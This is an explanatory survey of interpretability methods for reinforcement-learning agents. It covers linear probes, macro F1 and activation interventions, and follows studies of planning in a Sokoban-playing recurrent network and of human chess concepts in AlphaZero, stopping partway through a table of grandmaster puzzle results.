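# Interpretability methods built for one environment, and whether they carry over to other agents

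## What it means to interpret an agent and to carry a method over

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of it is about networks that classify images or continue a text. A smaller part is about agents, which are trained networks that receive observations from an environment, such as a board game or a maze, and choose actions in it. Researchers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights so that actions leading to reward become more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting strategy, and people can't read it directly from the weights.

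The overview *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* sorts attempts to recover such strategies into four families. Attribution methods mark the parts of an observation that influenced an action. Example-based methods pick out revealing episodes of play. Mechanistic methods trace a behaviour to particular components of the network. Concept-based methods search the numbers the network computes internally for meaningful properties of the situation, such as the number of rooks left on a chess board. A typical concept-based study examines one network in one small world whose rules the researcher knows completely. Whether its results hold for other agents in other worlds is a separate question, and discussing it requires defining some terms.

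### A world with 240 states

A simple example is a grid of four rows and four columns, with an agent on one square and a coin on another. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right. Every step subtracts 0.01 from the agent's total reward, and reaching the coin adds 1 and ends the episode. The environment is this grid together with its rules, possible states and rewards. During an episode, the agent can be on any of the 16 squares and the coin on any of the other 15, which makes 16 × 15 = 240 possible states. The set of all these states is the state space, which here is small enough to print on a page or two.

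The agent observes 48 numbers, three for each of 16 squares. Exactly one of the three is a 1, and its position shows whether the square is empty, holds the agent or holds the coin. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of encoding for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where they looked for plans inside a model-free agent (one trained without a built-in model of how its environment responds). The coin-seeking agent's network uses the 48 numbers to compute several layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses those to compute a score for each move. The agent makes the move with the highest score. Its policy is the mapping from what it has observed to the action it takes. Suppose the middle layer has 32 activations. In a given situation, they form a vector, g.

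With 240 states, one could list the whole policy in a table, one move per state. The table would describe the behaviour completely but would not show how the network produces it, for instance whether it computes a route or has only memorised which move goes with which picture. Researchers look at g to find this out.

### Concepts, and the probes that read them

A concept is a property of a situation, or of the agent's future behaviour in it, with definite values that someone can label. For example, "Which side of the agent is the coin on?" is a concept with the values LEFT, RIGHT and NEITHER. The standard definition treats a concept as a function of the network's input alone. Bush and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for agents, because an agent's actions shape what it will face later, and a planning agent may well represent its own future moves. They therefore define a concept as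 a function of the agent's weights and past observations as well. Their definition covers concepts such as "From which direction will the agent next step onto this square?" A researcher can label this concept only after the episode has ended, and the same board can have different labels for two agents with different policies.

In both examples, the researcher used knowledge of the environment to choose the concept in advance. Hand-chosen concepts are the norm in this literature, though some later work uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn features without concept labels.

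To find out whether g carries a concept, researchers fit a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool for image classifiers and compared it to a thermometer, since it takes a reading without altering the network. The agent plays many episodes. At each step the researcher stores g together with the correct label, then trains a linear classifier to predict the label from g, and tests it on fresh episodes. For each class k the classifier has a weight vector w_k as long as g, and it computes a score called a logit:

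l_k = w_k · g

That is, each class's logit is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors (many versions also add a constant). The probe outputs the class with the highest logit. With three activations instead of 32, if g = (0.5, 2, −1), w_LEFT = (1, 1, 0), w_RIGHT = (0, −1, 1) and w_NEITHER = (1, 0, 1), the logits are 2.5, −3 and −0.5, so the probe outputs LEFT.

Researchers deliberately keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier could work out the concept itself or memorise its training data. Its success would then not show that the network represents the concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomly assigned labels that only memorisation could reproduce. The gap between scores on real and random labels tended to be large for linear probes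 and small for non-linear ones.

A linear probe can get every test case right without showing that the network computed the concept. For example, a linear classifier can find the coin's side directly from the raw observation. It weights the agent's square by its column number and the coin's square by minus its column number, then adds the two. The sum is positive when the coin is to the agent's left, negative when it is to the right, and zero when they share a column. Researchers therefore train a baseline probe, which is the same classifier fitted to the raw observation, and count only the margin by which the probe on the activations beats it.

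"The agent and the coin are in the same row" is different because no linear probe can read it from the raw observation. Any linear score on the observation is the sum of a term that depends on the agent's position and a term that depends on the coin's. If each of them can be in row 1 or row 2, the scores for the two same-row cases have the same total as the scores for the two different-row cases, so no threshold can have the first pair above it and the second pair below. If a linear probe reads this concept from g, the network's computation has made it readable.

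A probe's accuracy does not necessarily come from the network's training. Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained digit classifier and found that its random layers alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%. For this reason, Belinkov lists a randomised copy of the network among the comparisons that studies use, along with the score from always guessing the most common label.

### When one label dominates

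In grid environments, one label can be so common that a classifier's accuracy is misleading. The agent crosses only a few squares on its way to the coin, so the answer to "from which direction will the agent next step onto this square?" is usually NEVER. Suppose that of 100 labelled squares, 90 are NEVER, 5 are LEFT and 5 are RIGHT (leaving out the vertical directions for simplicity). A classifier that always answers NEVER is 90% accurate, even though it has learned nothing about where the agent will go.

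Macro F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's answers of that class that are right, and recall is the share of that class's true cases that it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is 0 for a class the classifier never gets right. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Compare the constant answer with a probe that finds 4 of the 5 LEFT squares and 4 of the 5 RIGHT ones, calls the two it misses NEVER, and raises one false alarm for each direction on a NEVER square:

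| | Always NEVER | Working probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 96% |
| F1 for NEVER | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| F1 for LEFT | 0 | 0.80 |
| F1 for RIGHT | 0 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.32 | 0.86 |

A useless classifier and a good one can differ by only six points in accuracy, but the gap is clear in macro F1. The results were similar when Bush and colleagues fitted a baseline probe to single squares of the raw Sokoban observation. The probe reached an F1 of 0.90 on NEVER, 0 on three of the four directions and 0.23 on the fourth, which gives a macro F1 of 0.23.

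### From present to used

A probe that beats its baselines shows that the activations contain the concept in an accessible form, but not that the policy depends on it. The researcher trains the probe separately, after the network has been trained, and the probe's training does not involve the agent's choice of action. Suppose each coin is red or blue at random and the colour affects neither reward nor movement. The network may still pass the colour from layer to layer, where a probe will detect it. Belinkov reports a similar result in language models from Ravichander and colleagues, whose probes recovered sentence properties that were of no use in the task the model had learned.

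An intervention tests for use. The researcher changes the activations deliberately while the network is running and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. One simple form adds a probe's own weight vector to the activations:

g′ = g + α w_k

where α sets the strength. In the example above the coin is on the left. Adding w_RIGHT once gives g′ = (0.5, 1, 0), and the probe still reads LEFT. With α = 3 the vector becomes (0.5, −1, 2), the logits are −0.5 for LEFT, 3 for RIGHT and 2.5 for NEITHER, and the reading flips. That flip is arithmetic and proves nothing, since adding w_k always raises the logit for k by α times the squared length of w_k. The evidence is in what the agent does next. If it walks right, away from a coin that is plainly on its left, the later layers were using that direction in the activations.

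Adding a large enough vector in any direction may change the agent's moves, so an intervention needs a control. Bush and colleagues repeated their intervention with random vectors scaled to a similar length.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared many candidate directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, holding the side effect on unrelated text equal. The direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best changed the model's behaviour. The better steering directions lay closer to the straight line between the average activations of the two classes, whereas a good detector tilts away from that line to avoid directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.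 If the same is true of agents, an agent may use a concept even though adding the concept's probe vector has little effect.

### Three things that might carry over

When someone claims that an interpretability result "generalises", the claim can concern a finding, a fitted tool or a procedure.

A finding transfers when what researchers discovered in one agent also holds in another. A fitted tool transfers when a probe, a vector or anything else trained on one agent works on another without refitting. A finding can transfer even when the tool does not. If we copy the coin-seeking agent, shuffle the order of its 32 activations and reorder the next layer's weights to match, the copy makes the same move in all 240 states, and every finding about the original is true of it. But the original's probe fails on the copy because its weights now multiply the wrong activations. Separate training runs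 can cause the same mismatch or a larger one, since, as Alain and Bengio observe, two instances of one model may give their neurons entirely different roles. So when Bush and colleagues looked for their Sokoban concepts in networks of other sizes and in one of a different design, they trained new probes for each network, and they found the concepts again.

The reverse can also happen, where a tool still works but the finding made with it no longer holds. For example, an agent might be trained where red coins give double the reward, then trained further where colour has no effect on reward. The old probe may still read the colour correctly long after colour has stopped affecting the agent's moves.

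Translating a probe is a middle course between refitting it and reusing it unchanged. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of two language models on neutral text, without concept labels, and used it to transfer probes from one model to the other. The translated probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria fixed beforehand. Fitting the map requires running both models on the same inputs. This is possible for two agents that play the same game, but not for a maze agent and a chess agent, because they have no observations in common.

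Evidence on translated tools for agents is thin. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained three agents on 7×7 Go, sorted each agent's activations into 64 clusters and trained small policies that received only the cluster number. Plugging one agent's small policy into another agent's clusters won 9.2% of games against a standard Go program, and about 69% after Pravetz matched the clusters by similarity. But four of the six pairings failed to beat the program reliably, random matchings won anywhere from 0 to 96%, and a degenerate matching that made the policy output one fixed action won 97%. Because a fixed action can win that often, the win rate against this program is a poor measure of whether any strategy transferred. The experiment does illustrate that one agent's tool may be useless on another until someone aligns the two.

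A procedure transfers when the same steps work on another agent once someone supplies new concepts, labels and tests. Bush and colleagues describe three steps: probe for concepts the agent might plan with, watch how those representations develop as the agent computes, and intervene on them. For the Atari game Breakout, they suggest probing for the bricks that the agent will remove over the next ten hits of the ball. This concept is new, and no Sokoban probe could help there. When they tried a small version of Pac-Man, the probing step carried over but the original finding did not. The Sokoban concept of approach direction barely showed up in that agent, though a variant limited to the next 16 steps gave better results.

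There are three views of what a collection of single-agent studies is worth. The first is that findings from separate agents and environments add up to a general account of how trained agents work. Its supporters can appeal to universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and mechanisms. A more modest view is that only the procedure carries over, and researchers must produce new concepts, probes and conclusions for each agent. The least hopeful view is that each environment needs its own study from scratch, because even the steps of the procedure depend on conveniences that another environment may lack.

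## How plans were found inside an agent that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the board is an 8×8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent solves a level by getting a box onto every target. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and if it steps onto a square that holds a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction, provided nothing is in the way. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable even if the agent doesn't get stuck until much later.

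On a board with no inner walls, four boxes and an agent can be arranged in about 38 million ways for each placement of the targets. That is too many states to print as a table, unlike the coin-seeking agent's 240. But the researcher still knows the rules, the position of every object and the exact effect of any move.

Some agents are built to plan. MuZero, for example, runs a search algorithm over a learned model of its environment before each move. Model-free agents have no such component, but in 2019 Guez and colleagues designed one, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), that rivalled model-based agents at Sokoban and solved more levels when it had to wait before its first move. This suggests planning, though a large stock of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues looked inside the network to find out whether it was planning. They counted an agent as planning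 if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

### A network laid out like the board

Each observation contains seven numbers for each of the 64 squares, and a stack of three layers processes them. Each layer has a memory, called its cell state, that carries over from one move to the next. The layers are convolutional, meaning that each layer applies the same small set of weights at every position and computes the new values there mainly from the surrounding 3×3 patch. The stack runs three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The name DRC(3,3) refers to the three layers and the three ticks.

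A cell state in this network is an 8 × 8 × 32 block of numbers. It has the same height and width as the board, so each square can have its own 32 activations in every layer. The design doesn't enforce this correspondence, because training could have stored the information about a square anywhere. Bush and colleagues built their probes on the assumption that the network would keep each square's information at the matching position.

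They trained the agent for 250 million moves on a public collection of Sokoban levels called Boxoban.

### Two concepts and 160 weights

What would a plan look like in this network? Bush and colleagues reasoned that a square's next state in Sokoban depends only on its neighbours, so that an agent would find it natural to plan in terms of single squares. They chose two concepts:

- Agent Approach Direction: from which direction the agent will next step onto this square.
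- Box Push Direction: in which direction the agent will next push a box off this square.

Each concept gives a square one of five labels: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER. Suppose a box is on square a, with b and then c to its right, and the agent will push it right twice to a target on c. Box Push Direction is RIGHT for a and b and NEVER for c. After the first push, the label for a changes to NEVER unless another box will cross it later. Labels therefore change with every move, and a program assigns them from a recording of the finished episode.

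The smallest probe reads the 32 activations at one position and predicts which of five classes the matching square belongs to. It has one weight for each activation and class, or 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A probe that reads the surrounding 3×3 patch has 9 × 32 × 5 = 1,440 weights. A linear probe that read a whole layer and labelled all 64 squares at once would need 2,048 inputs and 320 outputs, or 655,360 weights. Using the same small probe on every square also provides 64 training examples per move. The 3,000 training episodes contained 106,600 moves, which gives about 6.8 million labelled squares.

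Bush and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 other episodes. Averaging their scores for the five classes gives these macro F1 values:

| Concept and probe | Raw observation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction, one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent Approach Direction, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box Push Direction, one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
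| Box Push Direction, 3×3 patch | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The baseline was bound to do badly on single squares, because the contents of one square are almost no help in predicting what will happen there. The probe on the activations scores much higher, which shows that the network combines information from elsewhere on the board and stores the result at the right square. Widening the view to nine squares roughly doubles the baseline's score but adds at most 0.08 to the score on the activations. Most of the information the probe uses is therefore already at the square itself, which supports the assumption of spatial correspondence.

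Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent represents directions or only which squares it will use. They trained probes for simplified concepts with just two values, NEVER and AGAIN. These probes scored only slightly higher than the probes for concepts that include directions, which suggests that the network does represent directions.

### Watching a plan take shape

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows for all 64 squares on one board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Within the agent's first few moves, they often made up a complete solution. The agent's own route contained more mistakes than the boxes' routes, but most mistakes disappeared a few moves later.

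To test whether more computation improves the plan, the researchers forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes. This gave the network 15 extra ticks, and they applied the probes after each one. The macro F1 rose over the ticks for both concepts, meaning that the plan matched the agent's later moves better the longer the network ran.

A further test used handmade levels with a corridor. One box stands next to a target at the corridor's entrance, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If the agent searches backward from the far end, it should need more time when the corridor is longer. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2 without waiting, but needed two waiting steps to reach that rate at length 10 and three at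 length 14.

The pictures suggest that the agent searches by growing paths forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet, with several paths growing during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel form of bidirectional search, a standard planning technique. In some episodes, the arrows first lead a box through a corridor where the agent could never get behind it to push it, and a longer route then replaces them. In others, two boxes start out with the same target and one is later rerouted. The researchers interpret these revisions as the agent evaluating its plans, which their definition of planning requires.

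The researchers also changed the levels in ways that never occurred in training. When they removed the agent from the board, routes between boxes and targets still formed, although in some levels the routes later vanished for unknown reasons. When a new wall blocked a route, the plan changed to go around it. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

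This evidence is weaker than the probe scores. It consists of about five illustrated episodes for each pattern, most of them on levels designed to make the pattern visible, and a person has to judge whether a changed arrow means a rejected plan. Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and base the stronger claim on their interventions.

### Steering the agent onto the longer route

The interventions used levels designed to offer the agent a short route and a long one. In 25 levels, the routes are for walking to the boxes, and in another 25, they are for pushing the last box to its target. Reflecting and rotating the levels expanded each set to 200 levels. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

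Bush and colleagues intervened by adding the probes' weight vectors to the cell state at chosen squares. On the squares of the short route, they added the vector for NEVER at every step. On the first square of the long route, they added the vector for the appropriate direction until the agent or the box started moving that way. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successes when they changed one layer at a time, with the standard deviation over five probes or five random vectors of similar length.

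| Changed layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

For the agent's path, the five random vectors had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9. Five values between 0 and 100 can only produce those figures if at least one is above 60, so at least one random vector sent the agent the long way in most of the levels. This is probably because the levels offer only two routes, and anything that disturbs the short one may leave the other. The 98.8% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The box result at layer 3 is better evidence, with 80.6% against 4.1%.

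A third set of 200 corridor levels helps to rule out the possibility that the added vectors merely disrupt the agent. The agent solves none of these levels unless it gets time to wait. When Bush and colleagues added a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the near box out of the way, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. Which vector worked depended on the layer. At layer 2, the box vectors did no better than random ones, while the agent vectors were highly successful.

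The researchers also examined copies of the network saved every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. The copies in which probes could read the two concepts well were also the ones that solved more levels when given time to wait. This is a correlation across stages of one training run, but it links the decoded plans to the behaviour that first raised the question.

### Where knowledge of Sokoban entered

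Every step of this study drew on things the researchers already knew about the puzzle or the network.

| Step | What the researchers supplied | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing concepts | Future directions of the agent and the boxes, square by square | They knew that pushing boxes is the hard part and that each square interacts only with its neighbours |
| Labelling | One of five values for every square at every step | Episodes end, and every move and push in the recording is unambiguous |
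| Probing | One small classifier for all squares | The network's layout matches the board |
| Giving extra time | Steps in which the agent stands still | Nothing on the board moves while the agent waits |
| Reading the plans | Judgements about which routes work and which boxes compete for a target | They could work out legal solutions themselves |
| Intervening | Handmade levels with exactly two routes, or with a trap | They could build any level they liked, and a rotated level obeys the same rules |

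Bush and colleagues state their main assumptions. They describe their first step as finding "environment-specific concepts" that could be useful for planning, and they justify using single-square concepts by pointing to Sokoban's local rules. They hypothesize that the agent's cell state matches the board, and they consider only concepts that a linear probe can read. The results supported these assumptions. If the probes had failed, though, the researchers could not have told whether the agent had no plan or had one based on concepts they hadn't thought of.

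The researchers did not supply the probes with correct solutions, only with what this agent went on to do, including its mistakes. The two concepts also don't imply that paths should grow from both ends. The researchers found that by looking at the decoded arrows tick by tick.

The concept they suggest for Breakout, which bricks the agent will soon remove, would require rewriting much of the table. Defining it requires knowing that bricks matter and that hits of the ball are a sensible unit of time. The label covers the next ten hits, whereas the Sokoban labels cover the rest of the episode. The ball keeps moving, so an agent that stands still to think may miss it. Someone would also have to invent a Breakout equivalent of a level with two routes for the interventions.

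### Harder levels and larger boards

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) were studying the same kind of network at the same time, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained their own DRC(3,3) for about 2 billion steps and borrowed the two direction concepts, slightly changing the one for the agent. They objected that Bush and colleagues' handmade levels were toys, most of which need no long-term planning, and ran their own tests on the hardest standard levels.

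They also changed the intervention. Adding a fixed vector may push the probe's score too little or too far. If h is the vector of activations and p the probe's weight vector for the desired direction, they computed

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the score h·p to at least α. With α = 30, it adds just enough of p to raise a score of 4 to 30, and it adds nothing if the score is already 35. The researchers also set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

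The box probe reached an F1 of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Interventions with it changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if a case counts as a success when any of the three alternative directions works without creating an obvious dead end. The agent probe's rates on the same two measures were only 7.1% and 20.7%, far below the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues reported.

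The two groups measured different things. Bush and colleagues edited the whole short route throughout an episode and checked which of two paths the agent took. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square and tried to change the agent's next move. The results probably also differ because the groups tested the agent in different situations. In later work, Taufeeque and his co-authors concluded that the part of the plan about the agent's own steps matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The handmade path levels test that situation, because the agent is still walking towards the boxes. If this explanation is correct, both results are right, and how strongly a concept appears to control an agent depends on which situations the researcher picks.

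The groups disagreed about whether the network searches, in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) concluded, with low confidence, that it does not. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none, and the thinking time a level needed did not correlate with the amount of search that A*, a classical planning algorithm, needed for it. Bush and colleagues used almost the same probes on almost the same network and described what it does as search. A probe reads out the current state of the plan, so how the network turns one state into the next remains a matter of interpretation.

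Waiting appears to help by giving the agent more time to plan, and training apparently taught it to gain that time by walking in circles. Early in a level, it sometimes circles without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles, and the decoded plan improved faster during circles than at other comparable times.

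The researchers also used what they had learned to run the network on boards of other sizes. Its convolutional part can process a board of any size, but the final part, which picks the move, accepts only the training size of 10×10, including the outer wall. They replaced it with probes that read the next move from the activations at each square, and pooled the answers. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. On simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 on, no matter how long it waited.

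### Reading the plan and the planner from the weights

A year later, part of the same group moved from studying activations to studying weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the DRC(3,3) network from the 2024 study. The network has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel holds one number for each square of the board, so it can be viewed as a picture of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye.

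Many of the network's channels could be interpreted without a probe. In 20 channels, a high value at a square means that a box there will move in one particular direction. Ten do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, four hold the agent's next move at its square, four spread that move across the board for the final part of the network, eight mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

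Once researchers know which channels hold the plan, they can see how it grows by looking at the weights between those channels. In a convolutional layer, these weights come in small grids called kernels. In a channel for "a box here will move right", the kernels pass a high value from a square to the square on its right, which extends a path forward from a box, and to the square on its left, which extends a path backward from a target. Weaker kernels pass values between channels for different directions, which produces turns.

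A simplified example with invented numbers shows the principle. Four squares lie in a row, with a box on the first and a target just beyond the fourth, so the channel starts at (1, 0, 0, 1). In each tick, every square adds half of each neighbour's value to its own, and the result is kept between −1 and 1. After one tick the row is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1), and after two it is (1, 1, 1, 1), a complete route. If there is a wall on the fourth square, the network marks that square with a negative value. The row then starts at (1, 0, 0, −1) and becomes (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) after one tick, so the plan no longer includes the step next to the wall.

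Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found this kind of pruning in the real network. On a level with a dead end, negative values from the wall ran back along the path until an alternative route took over. When the researchers forced those values to be positive, the network planned straight through the wall. A separate set of weights makes channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the stronger of two competing routes stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active.

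This account explains several things the probes had left open. The network does represent rival routes side by side and has a mechanism for choosing among them, which the 2024 study had failed to find. Short routes normally win because they connect first, and the plan does not record length. When the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each missing two squares, it chose the longer one. The agent failed on large boards because the values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the relevant recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25×25.

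This approach took less prior knowledge than probing in one respect, because reading a channel requires no labelled training set. Interventions on the channels also worked better than interventions with the 2024 probes, at 86.3% against 82.5% for box moves and 53.2% against 20.7% for agent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is because probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

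The weight-level study did away with the probes but kept the hand-chosen concepts, and in most other respects it needed more tailoring to the game and the network. Someone had to look at 96 channels and recognise box routes in them, which requires knowing what a box route is. The researchers also had to correct for channels that were shifted by up to two squares relative to the board. To check their labels, they tried to predict each channel from 5 features of the current board and 12 features of the future (box movement, agent movement and next action, each in four directions). These features closely resemble the concepts that Bush and colleagues had picked. The analysis also relied on the exact equations of this type of network. The researchers used an automatic labelling method to find similar channels and kernels in four more training runs, but it still scores channels by how well they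 predict future box and agent moves.

### What one agent can establish

Before this work, it was an open question whether a model-free agent could learn to plan internally. One example is enough to show that it's possible, so if the DRC(3,3) plans, the answer is yes, even if other agents don't. The case that it plans rests on several kinds of evidence that could have conflicted but didn't, and the weight-level account makes that case much stronger.

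Studying one agent can't show how common this kind of planning is. Bush and colleagues point out that Sokoban suits bidirectional search unusually well, because boxes and targets are obvious places to start searching forward and backward. Many environments have neither. The agent may extend paths in parallel partly because convolution updates all squares at once. A single study combines one puzzle, one network design and one training method, so there is no way to tell which of them a finding depends on. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) list this among their limitations, and say that a different architecture or game may well produce a different algorithm.

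Even for this one network, the explanation doesn't cover how the agent decides to leave one box halfway, work on another and come back. Moving the agent's starting position by a single square sometimes changes which plan it picks, and nobody has explained why.

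## Chess and Othello studies, where every position can be labelled

Like Sokoban, chess and Othello are convenient to study because the rules are exact, the board shows the whole situation, and a program can compute the result of any move. Chess also has many ready-made labels. Players have named the things that matter in a position, such as pins, forks and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), and programmers have turned many of these ideas into code for chess engines, the programs that play and analyse chess. A researcher who wants to know whether a network represents king safety can label 100,000 positions by running an engine's king safety function on them.

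Chess engines play far better than any human, so researchers can use them to find the best move in a position and to collect positions in which only one move wins. Controlled comparisons are also easy, because removing a pawn from a chess position usually leaves it legal. Othello has simpler rules, and a short program can work out what is on every square from the list of moves alone.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

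DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs to explore continuations before AlphaZero moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied the network without the search. They asked whether it had learned to represent human chess concepts, and reasoned that if it hadn't, deeper investigation was unlikely to be fruitful.

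McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as a function of the network's input, a definition that Bush and colleagues later found too narrow for agents. Many of their concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine, which rates a position by adding up scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns. McGrath and colleagues used both the separate scores and the total. They also wrote 116 concepts of their own, mostly specific features such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

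The main part of the network has 20 layers with 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations each. The researchers took positions from human games and fitted a separate linear probe for each concept at each layer, in many copies of the network saved during a million training steps. With so many activations, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, so the researchers added a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input and tried to predict random numbers from the activations.

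Most of the Stockfish concepts are numbers rather than classes, so the researchers scored those probes with r²:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 2.5, r² is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. A probe that always predicts the mean gets 0.

Probes could predict many concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from its input. For Stockfish's total score, r² was above 0.75 from about the tenth layer on, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Many concepts started to become predictable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave similar results, which is some evidence that the finding isn't specific to one run. Researchers have applied similar methods to Hex and Go.

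Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to read in the early layers and much harder to read later. The network may use threats for further calculations and then discard them or store them in a non-linear form. But the probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate kept improving in later layers, which McGrath and colleagues took as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search.

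A low score is harder to interpret, and the probe's own limits probably cause some of the low scores. Suppose one of the 256 channels has a high value on the square of any enemy queen that can be captured. A probe limited to a few non-zero weights will use them on the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest. The small probe that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban avoids this problem by applying the same weights to every square, but it works only for concepts that belong to single squares, not for king safety or mobility, which concern the whole board.

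A probe can also miss an engine's score for good reasons, because the score reflects how that engine was built. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 extreme cases where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore this because Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the threatened queen.

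The study did not intervene on the concepts, so it shows which ones can be read from the network but not whether the network uses them. The researchers explain that testing for use is difficult in chess because changing one concept on the board can change another. If a queen is pinned, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check, so nobody can change "the queen can be captured" without also changing "the king is in check". Editing the activations instead might put the network into a state that no real position produces.

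### Looking for concepts that people lack

Researchers who probe only for human concepts can't find any others. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to avoid this limitation by extracting concepts from AlphaZero's choices.

Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. In each position, the search examines many lines of play and chooses one. The researchers assumed that a concept explains this choice and corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. To find v without human labels, they let z be the activations for a position and looked for the v with the smallest total weight for which v · z is higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. When the purpose of a plan was to avoid something, they reversed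 the inequality.

This method produces many vectors, some of which mean nothing beyond the position they came from. The researchers first filtered them by testing whether they could be taught to another network. They collected positions that strongly express a vector and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves there. They then tested it on other positions that express the same vector, and compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only vectors that could be reconstructed better from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on human games.

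Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles over the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
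| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

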